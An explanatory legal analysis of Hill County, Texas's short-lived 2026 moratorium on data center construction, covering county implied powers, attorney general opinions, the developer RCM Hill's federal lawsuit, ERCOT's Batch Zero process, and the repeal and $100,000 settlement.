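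Counties have some powers that no statute spells out. For example, a county that has to maintain roads can presumably buy gravel without a law that specifically allows it. The test for these implied powers comes from Foster v. City of Waco, a 1923 Texas Supreme Court decision. A local government has the powers that a law expressly grants, those "necessarily or fairly implied" in the express powers, and those essential to its declared purposes, meaning "not simply convenient, but indispensable." If there is a "fair, reasonable, substantial doubt" about whether a power exists, the court denies it.

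Foster was about a city, but the same court applied its rule to a county official in State v. Hollins (2020). Chris Hollins, the Harris County clerk, was in charge of early voting there and planned to send every registered voter an application to vote by mail. The court decided that election law didn't give him that power, either expressly or by necessary implication, even if the mailing might have helped voters.

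No Texas court seems to have decided whether a county can adopt a construction moratorium. This was a particular problem for Hill County because, under Foster, doubt about a county's authority favors the developer.

### The law that lets cities pause construction

Texas has a moratorium law in chapter 212 of the Local Government Code, but it applies to cities. The Legislature made it stricter in 2025 through House Bill 2559. Under the Texas Legislature's *An Act relating to the imposition by a municipality of a moratorium*, a city must publish a newspaper notice at least 30 days before a hearing. It must also notify people who have asked in writing to hear about such proposals. The city must hold two hearings at least 30 days apart, according to Texas Policy Research.

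The city's governing body then has to approve the pause by a three-fourths vote of all its members, according to the Texas Legislature's House analysis of the bill. The Legislature's *Bill Analysis* says the pause expires on the 90th day unless the city extends it. To extend it, the city has to make written findings that identify the problem, describe the progress made, set the length of the extension and show that the city can solve the problem in that time, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50.

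The 2025 changes also lengthened the wait before a city can impose a temporary pause. Previously, a city could do so soon after giving notice, so developers had less chance to rush in applications while the council deliberated. Now a council has to wait about 60 days from its first notice. If one had given that notice on May 12, it could not have voted until about July 11.

| | City moratorium since September 2025 | Hill County's moratorium |
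|---|---|---|
| Notice | At least 30 days before a hearing | An item on the court's public agenda |
| Hearings | Two, at least 30 days apart | One meeting, with nearly four hours of public comment |
| Vote | Three-fourths of all members | Three of five members |
| Length | 90 days, with an extension only after written findings | Up to 12 months |

These rules don't apply to counties, so Hill County didn't break them. But a city with a five-member council could not have adopted the same order, because it would have needed four votes and the pause would have been about four times as long as the rules allow.

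A defender of the county could argue that the city statute mainly restricts cities' power to adopt moratoriums. On that view, counties are free to adopt moratoriums on their own terms because the Legislature did not apply those restrictions to them.

The argument doesn't hold because counties don't start with the same broad powers as home-rule cities. A law that leaves counties out therefore gives them no power to pause construction. It would also be odd for the Legislature to require two hearings and a three-fourths vote from cities, which have more power over land, while letting counties stop construction for a year by a bare majority.

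In Chapter 231 of the same code, the Legislature lets certain counties zone particular areas, including part of Padre Island on the Gulf Coast. That chapter would have been largely unnecessary if every county already had an implied power to control what people build. Hill County has no zoning plan.

### The attorney general's opinion on solar farms

The closest official guidance came from a dispute over solar farms. When Franklin County, in Northeast Texas, was considering a moratorium on large commercial solar farms, its county attorney, Landon Ramsay, advised the commissioners that they lacked the authority to impose one, then asked the attorney general for an opinion. Angela Colmenero, who was filling in for Ken Paxton while he awaited an impeachment trial, answered in August 2023 in *Opinion No. AC-0003*.

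Colmenero found no statute that specifically let a commissioners court impose a solar moratorium. Franklin County had relied on its power over roads, so she also reviewed the road laws. A county can make rules for building and maintaining public roads, regulate traffic and set load limits with the state transportation department's agreement. It also has "general control" over roads, but the Texas Supreme Court held in a 2003 case between San Antonio and Boerne that this covers only matters related to public travel.

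She concluded that solar companies had to follow valid road rules like everyone else, but that a court would probably find the moratorium invalid if Franklin County used its road powers to stop activity unrelated to roads.

The other law Colmenero considered lets a commissioners court "enforce any law that is reasonably necessary to protect the public health." One of Franklin County's commissioners thought this was enough to pause construction. Colmenero disagreed because she read "enforce" to mean making people obey a law that already exists. The road statute lets counties "make and enforce" rules, so the Legislature knew how to give counties both powers.

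That reasoning is a serious problem for Hill County, whose majority described the moratorium as a public health and safety measure. Unless a health law already prohibited the data centers, the county would have been making a new law.

The facts are similar, but Franklin County's draft would also have banned operating a solar farm and testing a site, while Hill County mainly restricted the start of construction. Colmenero considered only the road and health laws that the county and its supporters had raised. She expressly left open whether a county's other regulatory powers could support a moratorium, and Hill County's order also mentioned drainage and groundwater.

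It makes little difference that one dispute was about solar panels and the other about data centers, because a county's power over roads doesn't depend on what the trucks carry. Since Hill County's order presumably covered solar farms too, the opinion would apply almost exactly to a company planning one.

In a footnote to the opinion, Colmenero also explained that a moratorium typically suspends an existing system of licenses or permits, and that Franklin County hadn't identified one. Hill County had the same problem. A city council can tell its staff to stop accepting building permit applications, but Hill County had no such applications to stop. It claimed more power than an ordinary pause requires, because it had to ban construction outright and its waiver created a new approval.

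Attorney general opinions do not bind Texas courts, though judges can find them persuasive, according to the legal software company Ezel. Gary E. Smith, a lawyer for Franklin County residents who were suing solar companies, said such an opinion has "no legal effect whatsoever," according to The Texas Tribune's *Texas counties don’t have the power to ban solar farms* (2023). He thought Franklin County could still enforce a properly drafted moratorium.

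A judge could reject the opinion, as Smith said, but it has a practical effect well before anyone goes to court. The Texas Association of Counties' *Can a county adopt and enforce a moratorium regarding commercial solar projects?* (2024) gives officials a one-word answer, "No," and cites Colmenero. That answer is firmer than her opinion, in which she predicts what a court would do about a few particular laws. The law firm Baker Botts read the opinion more cautiously in *Texas AG Provides Guidance on Local Efforts to Curb Solar Development*, concluding that she hadn't ruled out every solar moratorium.

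### The warnings from Holmes and Bettencourt

County Attorney David Holmes relied heavily on the solar opinion when he advised the commissioners on May 12. He called it "very analogous" to the situation in Hill County, The Lakelander reported. He also said the Legislature had given cities, but not counties, a limited power to impose moratoriums. He said even cities could have only two pauses of three months each, which matches the 90-day limit plus an extension.

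One member asked whether the court could revise the order to make it legal. "You can revise it however you want," Holmes replied, according to RCM Hill's complaint, but he didn't believe the county had the authority to adopt it. He thought the attorney general's office and developers might sue.

His advice was sound, though he was a little too sure that the solar opinion settled the matter. The opinion closely matched the county's situation on roads and public health, but it didn't address drainage or the division of land. His point about cities was stronger because it came from a statute. His answer about revisions followed from that point, since better wording would not have helped if the county had no power to stop construction.

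Holmes also mentioned a letter from State Senator Paul Bettencourt, a Houston-area Republican, about Hood County's proposed moratorium. Bettencourt and State Representative Jared Patterson sent it to Paxton on February 10, 2026, shortly before Hood County's commissioners rejected the proposal. They asked Paxton to investigate counties that tried to adopt a pause and to "explore any necessary legal actions," according to the conservative news site Texas Scorecard.

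Bettencourt argued that county commissioners can't claim any power unless it is "expressly conferred by the Constitution or statute," The Texas Tribune reported. He also pointed to House Bill 2559, the 2025 law on city moratoriums, which Patterson wrote and Bettencourt sponsored in the Senate.

Bettencourt overstates the rule. Under Foster, a county can also have powers that a law necessarily implies. If counties had only express powers, Hill County would easily lose, since nobody claims that a statute expressly lets counties pause construction. The county can still argue that a statute necessarily implies this power, though that argument is difficult.

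A court would give more weight to the text of the 2025 law than to the letter Bettencourt wrote about it the next year, even though he was a sponsor of the law and well placed to know whom its supporters had in mind. His letter mattered more as a warning that the state might get involved.

Hood County's attorney, the Texas Association of Counties and a law firm the county consulted had also concluded that it could not impose a moratorium, according to Texas Scorecard. Their agreement is useful evidence, but weaker than three independent conclusions would be, because they may all have relied on the same solar opinion.

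### The best case for the county

Robert Paterson, the land use planning professor, was more optimistic than Holmes. He told The Texas Tribune that Hill County was on "good grounds" because the moratorium had an end date and county leaders had said they needed to study risks to health and safety. He also thought the law was unclear because no good test case existed.

Pauses like Hill County's are common elsewhere in the country. By April 2026, at least 222 communities in 30 states had adopted moratoriums on data centers, solar farms, wind turbines or battery storage, according to *Moratorium Nation* (2026). Planners often use a pause to stop developers from rushing to build while officials write new rules. A pause is easier to defend when it comes with an end date and a real study.

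But they mostly help to show that a government used its power reasonably, not that it had the power in the first place. If a county can't stop construction for ten years, it needs a legal basis for stopping it for one. The end date would have mattered more for the separate claim that the county had taken RCM Hill's property without compensation.

Paterson was right that there was no test case, so Holmes could not be certain of losing. But this did not help the county much, because courts resolve doubts about county powers against the county.

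A better defense would rely on the county's existing duties. The Texas Supreme Court held in Anderson v. Wood (1941) that a commissioners court has broad discretion over how to carry out the duties the law gives it. Hill County could have argued that it had to protect its roads and manage drainage, that several very large projects were about to affect both, and that it needed time to write proper rules before construction began.

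This is a respectable argument, but it has to meet the "indispensable" requirement, and the county's own actions make that harder. The review policy the county adopted on June 4 was much weaker than the standards the majority had wanted, but it shows that the county could at least start gathering information without stopping construction. Each of the powers the county might have relied on also has its own problems.

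Roads are the most natural basis for the order, since heavy trucks were already damaging them. But the county has other ways to protect them. It can set load limits and require some operators of overweight trucks to post a bond to cover repairs. An earlier attorney general's opinion concluded that it can also require a permit to build an entrance onto a county road.

These tools have gaps. For example, a county can't require its own overweight permit from a trucking company that already has a state permit, so the company can avoid the bond that comes with the county permit. That supports Hill County's complaint that it lacked adequate tools. But the Legislature left that gap, and under Foster the county can't fill it simply because doing so would be useful. The order also allowed warehouses and quarries, so the county could hardly argue that it had to ban data centers to protect its roads.

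The county has more direct power over construction when it regulates **drainage and floodplains**. Texas lets counties restrict building on land likely to flood, partly so that residents can get federal flood insurance. A large data center covers a lot of ground with roofs and pavement, so rain runs off faster and can flood neighboring land.

Drainage concerns can't explain why the moratorium covered all unincorporated land, including hilltops. The county could have required flood studies or refused construction in a floodplain and left other sites alone. Drainage also can't explain why the order banned a 1,500-square-foot data center but allowed a warehouse a hundred times that size.

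Rules for subdividing land look at first like a possible basis for a pause, because county powers in this area have grown. According to Ezel's *TX GA-0648*, the attorney general concluded in 2008 that courts would no longer follow a 2004 decision that had denied counties power over lot sizes, because the Legislature had given counties broader authority.

But state law also limits what counties can control through subdivision rules, unless another law allows it. The prohibited subjects include whether land is used for business, industry or homes, and how large a building can be, according to an attorney general's opinion in the legal database Cetient. Hill County's order banned data centers above 1,000 square feet, so it restricted both use and size. A court could hardly find that the subdivision laws implied a power to do what they specifically prohibit.

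The rules may not have applied to Project Aquila anyway. RCM Hill planned to combine four adjoining parcels, and if it was buying each of them whole, nobody was dividing any land.

Groundwater and emergency response are even weaker grounds for a ban. A separate district is responsible for groundwater. Emergency response is closer to the county's work, but a general duty to help with fires and disasters doesn't obviously include the power to prevent construction that might cause them.

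The county could also have argued that the combined effect of eight data centers was greater than any single problem, because they could strain roads, drainage and fire departments all at once. That is probably the best planning reason for a pause, but legally it is closer to a claim of general power over public welfare, which counties don't have.

### Whether a narrower order could have worked

Smith thought a careful draft could save a county moratorium, while Holmes thought no revision would. Both may have been partly right, because a county can pause some of its own approvals even if it can't stop construction in general.

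A county that already requires a permit for each new entrance onto a county road could stop issuing these permits to heavy industrial sites for 60 days while it studied which roads and bridges could carry the traffic. The pause would suspend an existing approval that concerns roads, and it would treat a quarry and a data center alike if they needed the same number of trucks. A court could still decide that the county was using road permits to block data centers, but the county would have a specific statute to rely on.

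A pause on large construction in mapped floodplains would have a similar advantage. The county could point to its flood-control powers and explain why it needed more information before it let anyone build there.

Neither limits on county road entrances nor a floodplain rule would have done what most residents wanted. A developer whose land faced a state highway might not need an entrance onto a county road, and a floodplain rule would not affect a developer whose land was outside the floodplain. The county could have stopped fewer data centers if it had kept more closely to its powers.

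### Opinions and rulings since the vote

The county repealed the moratorium on June 4, eight days after RCM Hill sued, so no court ruled on the county's powers. The law firm K&L Gates, which advises investors in such projects, thought the quick reversal seemed to confirm that Texas counties lack broad authority to halt them (K&L Gates' *Facing a Federal Lawsuit, Hill County Repeals Blanket Pause* (2026)). The reversal is some evidence of how the county saw its chances, but a small county facing a $100 million claim might well give up even if it had a reasonable case.

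Other disputes have not settled the question either. In Hood County, developers and county officials have gone to court over permitting authority and state law, according to Texas Policy Research's *The Hood County Data Center Lawsuit*, but that dispute is about permits rather than a moratorium, so it may not provide an answer. Van Zandt County, in East Texas, unanimously adopted a moratorium on planned solar, wind and battery projects in February 2026, Texas Scorecard reported. That moratorium could have led to a test case, but there is no sign of a ruling on it.

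Attorney General Ken Paxton may be the next to address the question. Hood County's commissioners rejected a moratorium for the second time in February, then decided to ask him whether they had the authority to adopt one (KERA News, *Hood County rejects second data center moratorium*, 2026). They were still waiting for an answer on August 11 (Love, *Data center industry contributes thousands to Paxton campaign*, 2026). State law normally gives the attorney general 180 days to respond, which would have ended around August 22, but the office can take longer. It does not seem to have published an opinion since.

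Paxton's opinion on Hood County might not apply to Hill County, because Hood County can rely on its own law, Subchapter K. State Representative Shelby Slawson, who represents Hood County, argued that Subchapter K made the attorney general opinion cited by Bettencourt and Patterson "inapplicable" there. An opinion in Hood County's favor could depend entirely on that law. Lee (2026), in *North Texas county explores data center moratorium*, also warned that an opinion might not apply statewide. But if Paxton decides that even Hood County lacks the power to pause construction, Hill County's case would look even weaker.

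A less publicized request from Delta County, in Northeast Texas, is closer to Hill County's situation. Its county attorney asked whether counties can impose moratoriums on "certain energy and data facilities," according to a Texas Secretary of State notice. Hill County tried to stop almost the same combination of projects. The attorney general's office asked for legal briefs by March 25, 2026, seven weeks before Hill County voted, and does not appear to have published an answer.

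## The developer's lawsuit, the repeal and the settlement

On May 13, 2026, the day after the vote, RCM Hill wrote to the commissioners court and demanded that it repeal the moratorium by May 20. The court did not do so, and on May 27 the company sued in the Waco Division of the federal court for the Western District of Texas. The defendants were the county and the three officials who had voted yes: County Judge Shane Brassell and Commissioners Jim Holcomb and Larry Crumpton. The case, number 6:26-cv-00340, went to Judge Christopher R. Wolfe, according to Law360's *RCM Hill, LLC v. Hill County et al* (2026). Brassell told The Lakelander on May 29 that he couldn't comment on the lawsuit.

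The 64-page *Plaintiff's Original Complaint* is one side's account, and no court tested its allegations. Press reports differ from it in places. Goldenstein placed the court in Austin, but the case was in Waco. He also wrote of "$80 million of development," but the $80 million was the price of the land. KXXV reported that RCM Hill had invested millions in the project. In the complaint, the company put the figure at nearly $1 million in one passage and more than $800,000 in others.

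RCM Hill alleged that the moratorium exposed the county to more than $100 million in damages, the figure in most headlines, and elsewhere wrote of losses in the hundreds of millions. It showed no calculation for either figure, and its formal list of requests left the amount of compensation for the court to determine.

### What RCM Hill had at stake

RCM Hill's contract price for the land was far above what the county's appraisal district thought most of it was worth. In round figures for an 800-acre site:

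- Contract price: 800 × $100,000 = $80 million
- Appraised value: 800 × $7,100 = $5.68 million
- Difference: $74.32 million

The difference is roughly what the company was willing to pay for the chance to build a data center there. RCM Hill had not lost that money, because it had not yet bought the land. If the project failed and RCM Hill could back out of its contracts, the landowners would miss out on most of the $74 million.

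RCM Hill alleged that the moratorium had reduced the value of its contracts to "less than zero." That would make sense if the company had to complete the purchases and pay more than the land was worth as farmland. But it described the contracts both as rights to buy and as commitments to pay, and it didn't explain what backing out would cost.

The company had spent less than $1 million so far, but the next bill was much larger. To stay in Batch Zero, the grid operator ERCOT's joint study of large projects, RCM Hill had to post $50,000 for each megawatt by July 24:

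1,235 MW × $50,000 = $61.75 million

Including the land, RCM Hill needed about $142 million, more than 140 times what it had spent. It planned to raise the deposit from the investors and lenders who, it alleged, lost interest after the vote. It didn't name any of them or claim that any had made a firm commitment.

RCM Hill prepares sites for other companies to use, so the $100 million probably included the profit it hoped to make on a site with a secure power supply. Without a signed tenant or buyer, it would have struggled to prove the size of that profit.

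### How a county could cost a project its place in Batch Zero

Utilities used to study each large project's effect on the grid separately. As requests multiplied, one project could change the results for another, and utilities had to keep repeating their studies. In Batch Zero, ERCOT studies the qualifying projects together and divides the available capacity among them. ERCOT's *PUCT Report* (2026), which contains the final rule, sorts projects into three groups:

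- Base load: Projects that are already running or far enough along that ERCOT counts their demand without studying it again.
- Studied load: Projects that ERCOT still has to study. They may get all the power they asked for, get part of it, or have to wait, according to ERCOT's *New Batch Connection Process for Large Electricity Users* (2026).
- Excluded load: Projects that don't qualify and must wait for a later batch.

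RCM Hill alleged that its transmission company phoned on May 12 to say that ERCOT had approved both grid studies for Project Aquila, which made the project eligible as a studied load. The commissioners adopted the moratorium the same day.

According to the complaint, the moratorium then threatened Aquila's place as follows:

1. A developer had to attest, meaning state under oath, that it held every discretionary approval required by local government or that it needed none.
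2. Until May 12, RCM Hill could attest that it needed none, and it had Brassell's letter to support this.
3. The moratorium's waiver was a discretionary approval, and RCM Hill didn't have one.
4. RCM Hill had to give its attestation to its utility by July 10. The utility had to send the information to ERCOT by July 24.
5. ERCOT would classify each project by August 7. Without the attestation, it would have to leave Aquila out.
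6. Aquila would then wait for a later batch.

RCM Hill put the delay at "a year or more" in one passage and roughly two years in another. Both figures could only be estimates because ERCOT had not yet written the rules for later batches.

The first step of the argument has a problem, because the final rule's requirement about discretionary approvals applies to only one way of qualifying as base load, and RCM Hill claimed that Aquila had qualified as studied load. A studied load needed an approved grid study, the $50,000 per megawatt, a right to the land (an option to buy was enough), and a separate set of disclosures. Unless those disclosures depended on local approvals, the moratorium would not have disqualified Aquila.

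RCM Hill also quoted a sentence that bars ERCOT from including any project that "does not meet" the requirements, but it left off the end, which in the final rule refers to the requirements for base load *or* those for studied load. A project that can't meet the base-load requirements can still be included as a studied load.

Base-load status would have been better for Aquila, since ERCOT would have counted its demand without further study. The route with the discretionary approvals also required a signed contract with a builder for the whole project. RCM Hill alleged that, without the moratorium, it could already have met that route's requirements. Another route required a developer to have a customer committed for at least five years and to have ordered the equipment with the longest delivery times. But the complaint doesn't mention a contract with a builder or a committed customer, so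 it is doubtful that Aquila would have qualified as base load under the final rule.

In fairness, the company was working from a draft dated May 15, and ERCOT published further changes three days later. A careful lawyer, or a lender deciding whether to provide $61.75 million, might have assumed the worst.

RCM Hill also called the approvals requirement "binary," meaning that a developer either met it or was excluded. That description turned out to be too strict. On July 23, ERCOT announced that developers who nearly met a requirement could ask for an exception, and that it would treat the requirement as met while the request was pending, according to its *Batch Zero Eligibility Submissions and Good Cause Exception Process for PGRR145* (2026). RCM Hill couldn't have known this when it sued eight weeks earlier.

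The dates are even stronger evidence against the claim. The state's Public Utility Commission approved the Batch Zero rule on June 18, and it took effect on July 11, according to ERCOT's *Implementation of the Batch Zero Process (PGRR145/NPRR1325)* (2026). The county had already repealed the moratorium on June 4, which gave RCM Hill 36 days before the July 10 deadline, so the moratorium could not have directly caused Aquila to lose its place.

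It could still have done so indirectly, because RCM Hill had 50 days after the repeal to find $61.75 million, and investors who had left in May might not have come back in time.

### What the company asked the court to do

The complaint contains seven claims. A repeal would have made some of them largely moot, but the others could have continued because RCM Hill sought damages for harm it claimed to have already suffered.

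| Claim | What RCM Hill wanted | Effect of the repeal |
|---|---|---|
| The county and its officials acted beyond their powers (two claims) | A ruling that the moratorium was void and an order against enforcing it | Largely moot |
| Taking of property, under the U.S. and Texas constitutions (two claims) | Compensation | Could continue |
| Denial of due process, under the U.S. Constitution | Damages and an order against enforcement | Damages claim could continue |
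| Denial of due course of law, under the Texas Constitution | An order against enforcement | Largely moot |
| Impairment of contracts and retroactive law, under the Texas Constitution | An order against enforcement | Largely moot |

K&L Gates' *Machines Fight Back* (2026) suggests that developers' strongest argument in Texas may be that a county lacks authority. Hill County very likely acted beyond its legal powers (ultra vires).

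But winning on that point would not have brought RCM Hill $100 million. The Texas Supreme Court held in City of El Paso v. Heinrich (2009) that a suit over acts beyond an official's legal authority can generally lead only to an order about future conduct, not payment for past harm. To get money, the company would have had to win on its weaker claims.

### Whether the moratorium took the company's property

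The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay "just compensation" when it takes private property for public use. The clearest example is a state taking a strip of someone's land for a highway, but a rule that restricts the use of land can also be a taking if it goes far enough. RCM Hill relied mainly on four U.S. Supreme Court decisions.

David Lucas paid $975,000 for two beachfront lots before South Carolina barred him from building homes on them. In Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council (1992), the Supreme Court held that a rule removing all economically beneficial use of land is normally a taking, whatever the government's reasons. Lawyers call this a per se taking because the owner doesn't have to win a broader argument about fairness.

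Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City (1978) covers rules that leave land with some value. In such cases, courts consider how much the rule costs the owner, how far it upsets the reasonable expectations behind an investment, and what kind of government action it is. New York City had refused to let the owner of Grand Central Terminal build an office tower above it. The owner lost, partly because it could keep using the terminal as before.

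RCM Hill cited First English Evangelical Lutheran Church v. County of Los Angeles (1987) to argue that a repeal would not end its claim. In that case, Los Angeles County had barred a church from rebuilding a flooded campground. The Supreme Court held that if a rule takes property, the government must pay for the time the rule was in force, even if it later drops the rule. The Court did not decide whether the county had taken the church's property, and a California court later ruled that it had not.

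Knick v. Township of Scott (2019) concerned a Pennsylvania woman whose township required her to let the public visit graves on her farm. The Supreme Court held that property owners can bring takings claims in federal court without first seeking compensation in state court. The ruling gave RCM Hill more choice about where to sue but didn't strengthen its claim.

### The precedent on temporary moratoriums

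The complaint doesn't cite the decision with the most similar facts, Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency (2002). The agency had halted most building on sensitive land around Lake Tahoe for 32 months while it wrote a development plan. Landowners argued that they had lost all use of their property during that time and that Lucas therefore entitled them to compensation.

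The Supreme Court disagreed, six to three. It reasoned that courts must consider the whole life of a property, not just the months when an owner can't build. Land that nobody can build on this year may be worth nearly as much as before, because the owner can build on it later. The Court held that a temporary moratorium is not automatically a taking and that courts should apply the Penn Central factors. It added that a pause of more than one year might deserve "special skepticism."

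Hill County's moratorium could have lasted up to a year but lasted 23 days, about 2% as long as the pause at Lake Tahoe. The per se claim was therefore very weak.

The claim would have been weak even if the ban had been permanent. By RCM Hill's own figures, the land would still have been worth about $7,100 an acre, 93% less than the contract price. In Palazzolo v. Rhode Island (2001), a landowner claimed that wetland rules had cut the value of his property from $3.15 million to $200,000, or about 94%. The Supreme Court held that this was not a total loss of economic use. RCM Hill argued that a data center was the only use that could justify the price it had agreed to pay. But the Lucas test depends on what an owner can still do with the land, and the owners of the Aquila site could still farm it.

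The company had a better argument under Penn Central, though still a difficult one. Its best point was about expectations, since it had spent 16 months on a site with no zoning and Brassell had confirmed in writing that the county required no building permit. Officials had also called the moratorium illegal before voting for it, which might have counted against the county. The Tahoe agency, by comparison, had clear authority to plan for the area and was using the pause to do so.

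But Brassell's letter described the existing rules and contained no promise about future ones. The 23-day interruption was also short for a project that had taken more than a year to reach the study stage. In Sheffield Development Co. v. City of Glenn Heights (2004), which RCM Hill cited, the Texas Supreme Court found no taking even though the city had stopped a developer for more than a year and then rezoned its land.

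By a rough calculation, the claim was worth far less than $100 million. Courts often measure a temporary taking by the property's rental value. If the Aquila site was worth the full $80 million and could earn 8% a year, 23 days of lost use would come to about $400,000, and a full year to $6.4 million. RCM Hill would have objected that this ignores its place in Batch Zero, which it considered extremely valuable. Losing that place could have cost the company far more than lost rent, but it still had its place when the county repealed the moratorium.

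### A contract is not the same as land

RCM Hill also had a problem that Lucas and the Tahoe landowners didn't have. It owned none of the land.

Contracts can count as property, but the government doesn't necessarily take a contract by making it less profitable. The leading case is Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States (1923). Omnia had a contract to buy steel well below the market price, and it lost a large profit when the government requisitioned the steel company's entire output during the First World War. The Supreme Court refused compensation because the government had taken the steel but only frustrated the contract.

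Hill County could have made the same argument more easily, since it didn't take the land. RCM Hill kept its right to buy the four parcels throughout the moratorium. The landowners might have had stronger claims, but none joined the suit.

The company relied on RRI Realty v. Southampton (1989), a federal appeals court decision from New York, to argue that an option to buy land can be property. The developer in that case lost anyway because the village had discretion to refuse the permit. RCM Hill could answer that Hill County had no lawful discretion to refuse it anything, which is a real difference between the cases.

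It also claimed that its eligibility for Batch Zero was property. This claim seems weaker, because eligibility only put a project into a study from which it might get no power at first, and regulators had not yet approved the Batch Zero rule.

There was also some tension between RCM Hill's claims that the moratorium was illegal and that the county owed compensation for it. In Lingle v. Chevron (2005), the Supreme Court explained that the duty to compensate assumes the government acted for a valid public purpose. If an act is invalid for other reasons, courts usually strike it down. Plaintiffs may make both arguments, but proving that the county had no power to act might have made it harder for RCM Hill to win compensation for a taking.

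### Due process

The Fourteenth Amendment forbids a state or local government to deprive anyone of property without due process of law. RCM Hill argued that the county had violated this both by using an unfair procedure and by making a decision so arbitrary that no procedure could justify it.

On procedure, the company complained that it had no meaningful chance to be heard before the moratorium damaged its position, and that the waiver had no clear standards or timetable. The objection to the waiver is fair, but governments generally don't owe each affected person a hearing before adopting a rule that applies to everyone. The Supreme Court settled this in Bi-Metallic Investment Co. v. State Board of Equalization (1915), when a Denver landowner objected to a citywide increase in property valuations. Hill County had also put the moratorium on a public agenda and listened to nearly four hours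 of comment, including from developers.

RCM Hill's argument that officials acted arbitrarily rested mostly on what they said on May 12. The developer alleged that they knew the moratorium was illegal and adopted it anyway, and that this "shocks the conscience." The phrase comes from the test courts use for extreme abuses by officials, such as police violence.

The recorded remarks would have embarrassed the county in court. But breaking state law doesn't by itself violate the federal constitution, and the commissioners had an ordinary reason for the moratorium, which was to learn how the projects would affect roads and water before anyone built them. Most judges would probably have considered it an unlawful attempt to deal with a real problem rather than the kind of abuse the test is meant for.

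### Whether the officials could have had to pay

RCM Hill sued Brassell, Holcomb and Crumpton in their official capacities, which is much the same as suing the county. On the federal due process claim, it also sued them as individuals, so in theory they could have owed damages themselves.

The three were unlikely to be held personally liable for their votes. In Bogan v. Scott-Harris (1998), the Supreme Court held that local lawmakers have absolute immunity for legislative acts such as voting, whatever their motives. RCM Hill conceded that this "may protect" the three, but argued that they could still be liable for enforcing the moratorium. Officials have weaker protection for enforcement, which doesn't cover violations of clearly established rights. But there is no sign that the county enforced the moratorium against anyone. The company might also have argued that a vote outside the commissioners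 court's powers wasn't a legislative act at all, but that would have been hard to win.

The county had no such immunity. If RCM Hill had won damages on a federal claim, the county would have had to pay them, mainly with taxpayers' money.

### Public Citizen's criticism

Adrian Shelley, the Texas director of Public Citizen, called the suit a "bullying tactic" and blamed state leaders for leaving counties to deal with data centers on their own. He wanted the state either to protect residents statewide or to give local governments more authority. Otherwise, he argued, counties would have to choose between giving up their way of life and facing lawsuits that could bankrupt them.

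He was right about the pressure. RCM Hill's damages claims were much weaker than its argument about county powers, but a county of 39,500 people can't easily risk losing $100 million, even if the chance is small. The county would also have had to pay lawyers for months or years to fight the lawsuit. A developer can use this kind of threat to stop a county before a judge considers the case.

"Bullying" is a less fair description of the whole suit. The county's attorney had told the commissioners they lacked the power to act, and RCM Hill gave them a week to back down. The company also had a real deadline in July. Without the suit, it might have had to wait up to a year for the moratorium to expire, and Shelley didn't suggest what else it should have done.

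### The repeal on June 4

The commissioners court held a special meeting on Thursday, June 4, eight days after RCM Hill sued. Residents again urged the court to keep the moratorium. After the court met privately with its lawyers, Martin Lake moved to repeal the moratorium and Scotty Hawkins seconded the motion, The Lakelander reported. Both had voted against the moratorium in May. All five members of the court voted for the repeal.

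Holcomb, who had proposed the moratorium, said that "some of our goals — not all of our goals" had been achieved, referring to the development rules also on the agenda that day. He said he was voting yes to protect residents from "a significant amount" of further liability. Crumpton said "We tried" and also gave liability as his reason.

Brassell told Goldenstein that he still considered the moratorium a success, although he would have loved to "stop every project." He said it had given the county time to prepare the new review policy, which he believed had a stronger legal basis.

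None of the three seems to have said that he had been wrong about data centers, or even that the moratorium was wrong. They had expected a lawsuit when they voted in May, but now a company had sued for a very large sum, and the county could avoid much of the risk by repealing a moratorium that its own attorney considered invalid.

At the same meeting, the court accepted Hawkins's resignation. He gave no reason and didn't comment publicly, according to The Lakelander's *Pct. 3 commissioner's resignation accepted* (2026). He had first won office in 2016, and his seat was not up for election again until 2028. There is no direct evidence that his departure was connected with the moratorium, despite the timing. He was on the winning side that day, and the colleagues he had opposed in May praised him.

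Crumpton said that he respected how Hawkins and Lake had voted in May and that they had been trying to protect the county. This is the clearest explanation on record for Lake's vote, though it isn't Lake's own. Hawkins kept his duties until a replacement took office. Brassell would normally have appointed the replacement, but because it was an election year, local party officials would choose candidates for the November ballot.

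### The settlement

RCM Hill's suit was still active the day after the repeal, KERA News reported. The company had argued from the start that it suffered damage the moment the county adopted the moratorium. Under First English, RCM Hill could keep asking for compensation for the 23 days.

RCM Hill withdrew the suit in July, and the county agreed to pay $100,000 toward the developer's attorney fees. Brassell told KXXV that the money would come from a contingency fund and that the county would not have to cut any services.

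The payment was a thousandth of the $100 million in the headlines, or about $2.50 per county resident, and only about a tenth of what RCM Hill had spent on the project. The company seems to have received nothing for its alleged losses, which suggests it didn't think the damages claims were worth pursuing. It already had what it most needed, and continuing to fight the local government would not have helped it attract investors.

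The county might have been able to avoid paying even the fees. A plaintiff who wins a federal civil rights case can usually recover attorney fees, but the Supreme Court held in Buckhannon v. West Virginia (2001) that a plaintiff doesn't count as the winner just because its suit led the other side to change course voluntarily. Hill County had repealed the moratorium without a court order, so RCM Hill would probably have had to win one of its remaining claims to recover fees. Continuing the case could easily have cost the county more than $100,000 in its own legal fees, though, and would have left it at risk of having to pay damages.

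It is unclear whether the settlement had other terms. A new letter confirming that Aquila needed no discretionary approval would have been especially useful to RCM Hill, which had asked the court to stop the county from refusing such a confirmation because of the moratorium. The county would have wanted RCM Hill to promise not to sue again over the same 23 days.

Brassell said the outcome felt "like a loss in many ways," but he defended the fight. "We lost $100,000. Somebody had to stand up for our citizens," he told KXXV. He thought the county had drawn state and national attention.

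Linda Pauley, who had opposed the Nexus project, told the station that the county could have avoided the dispute by copying Van Zandt County's moratorium on green energy projects. That seems unlikely, because Van Zandt's commissioners are subject to the same general limits on county power, and the attorney general's 2023 opinion on solar farms applies even more directly to their moratorium than to Hill County's. A developer with $80 million in land contracts could have made the same argument against Hill County whichever text the county had adopted.

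### Batch Zero after the settlement

RCM Hill still had to post its $61.75 million by July 24. It could use cash, a bank's letter of credit or a guarantee from a parent company with a good enough credit rating. It is unclear whether RCM Hill met the deadline.

Any project that met the deadline soon faced another delay. On August 3, Governor Greg Abbott told ERCOT and the Public Utility Commission to audit data centers before letting any more connect to the grid. ERCOT announced that it would miss the August 7 date for classifying projects, as Soos (2026) reported the next day in *Recent Developments in Texas Data Center Interconnections*.

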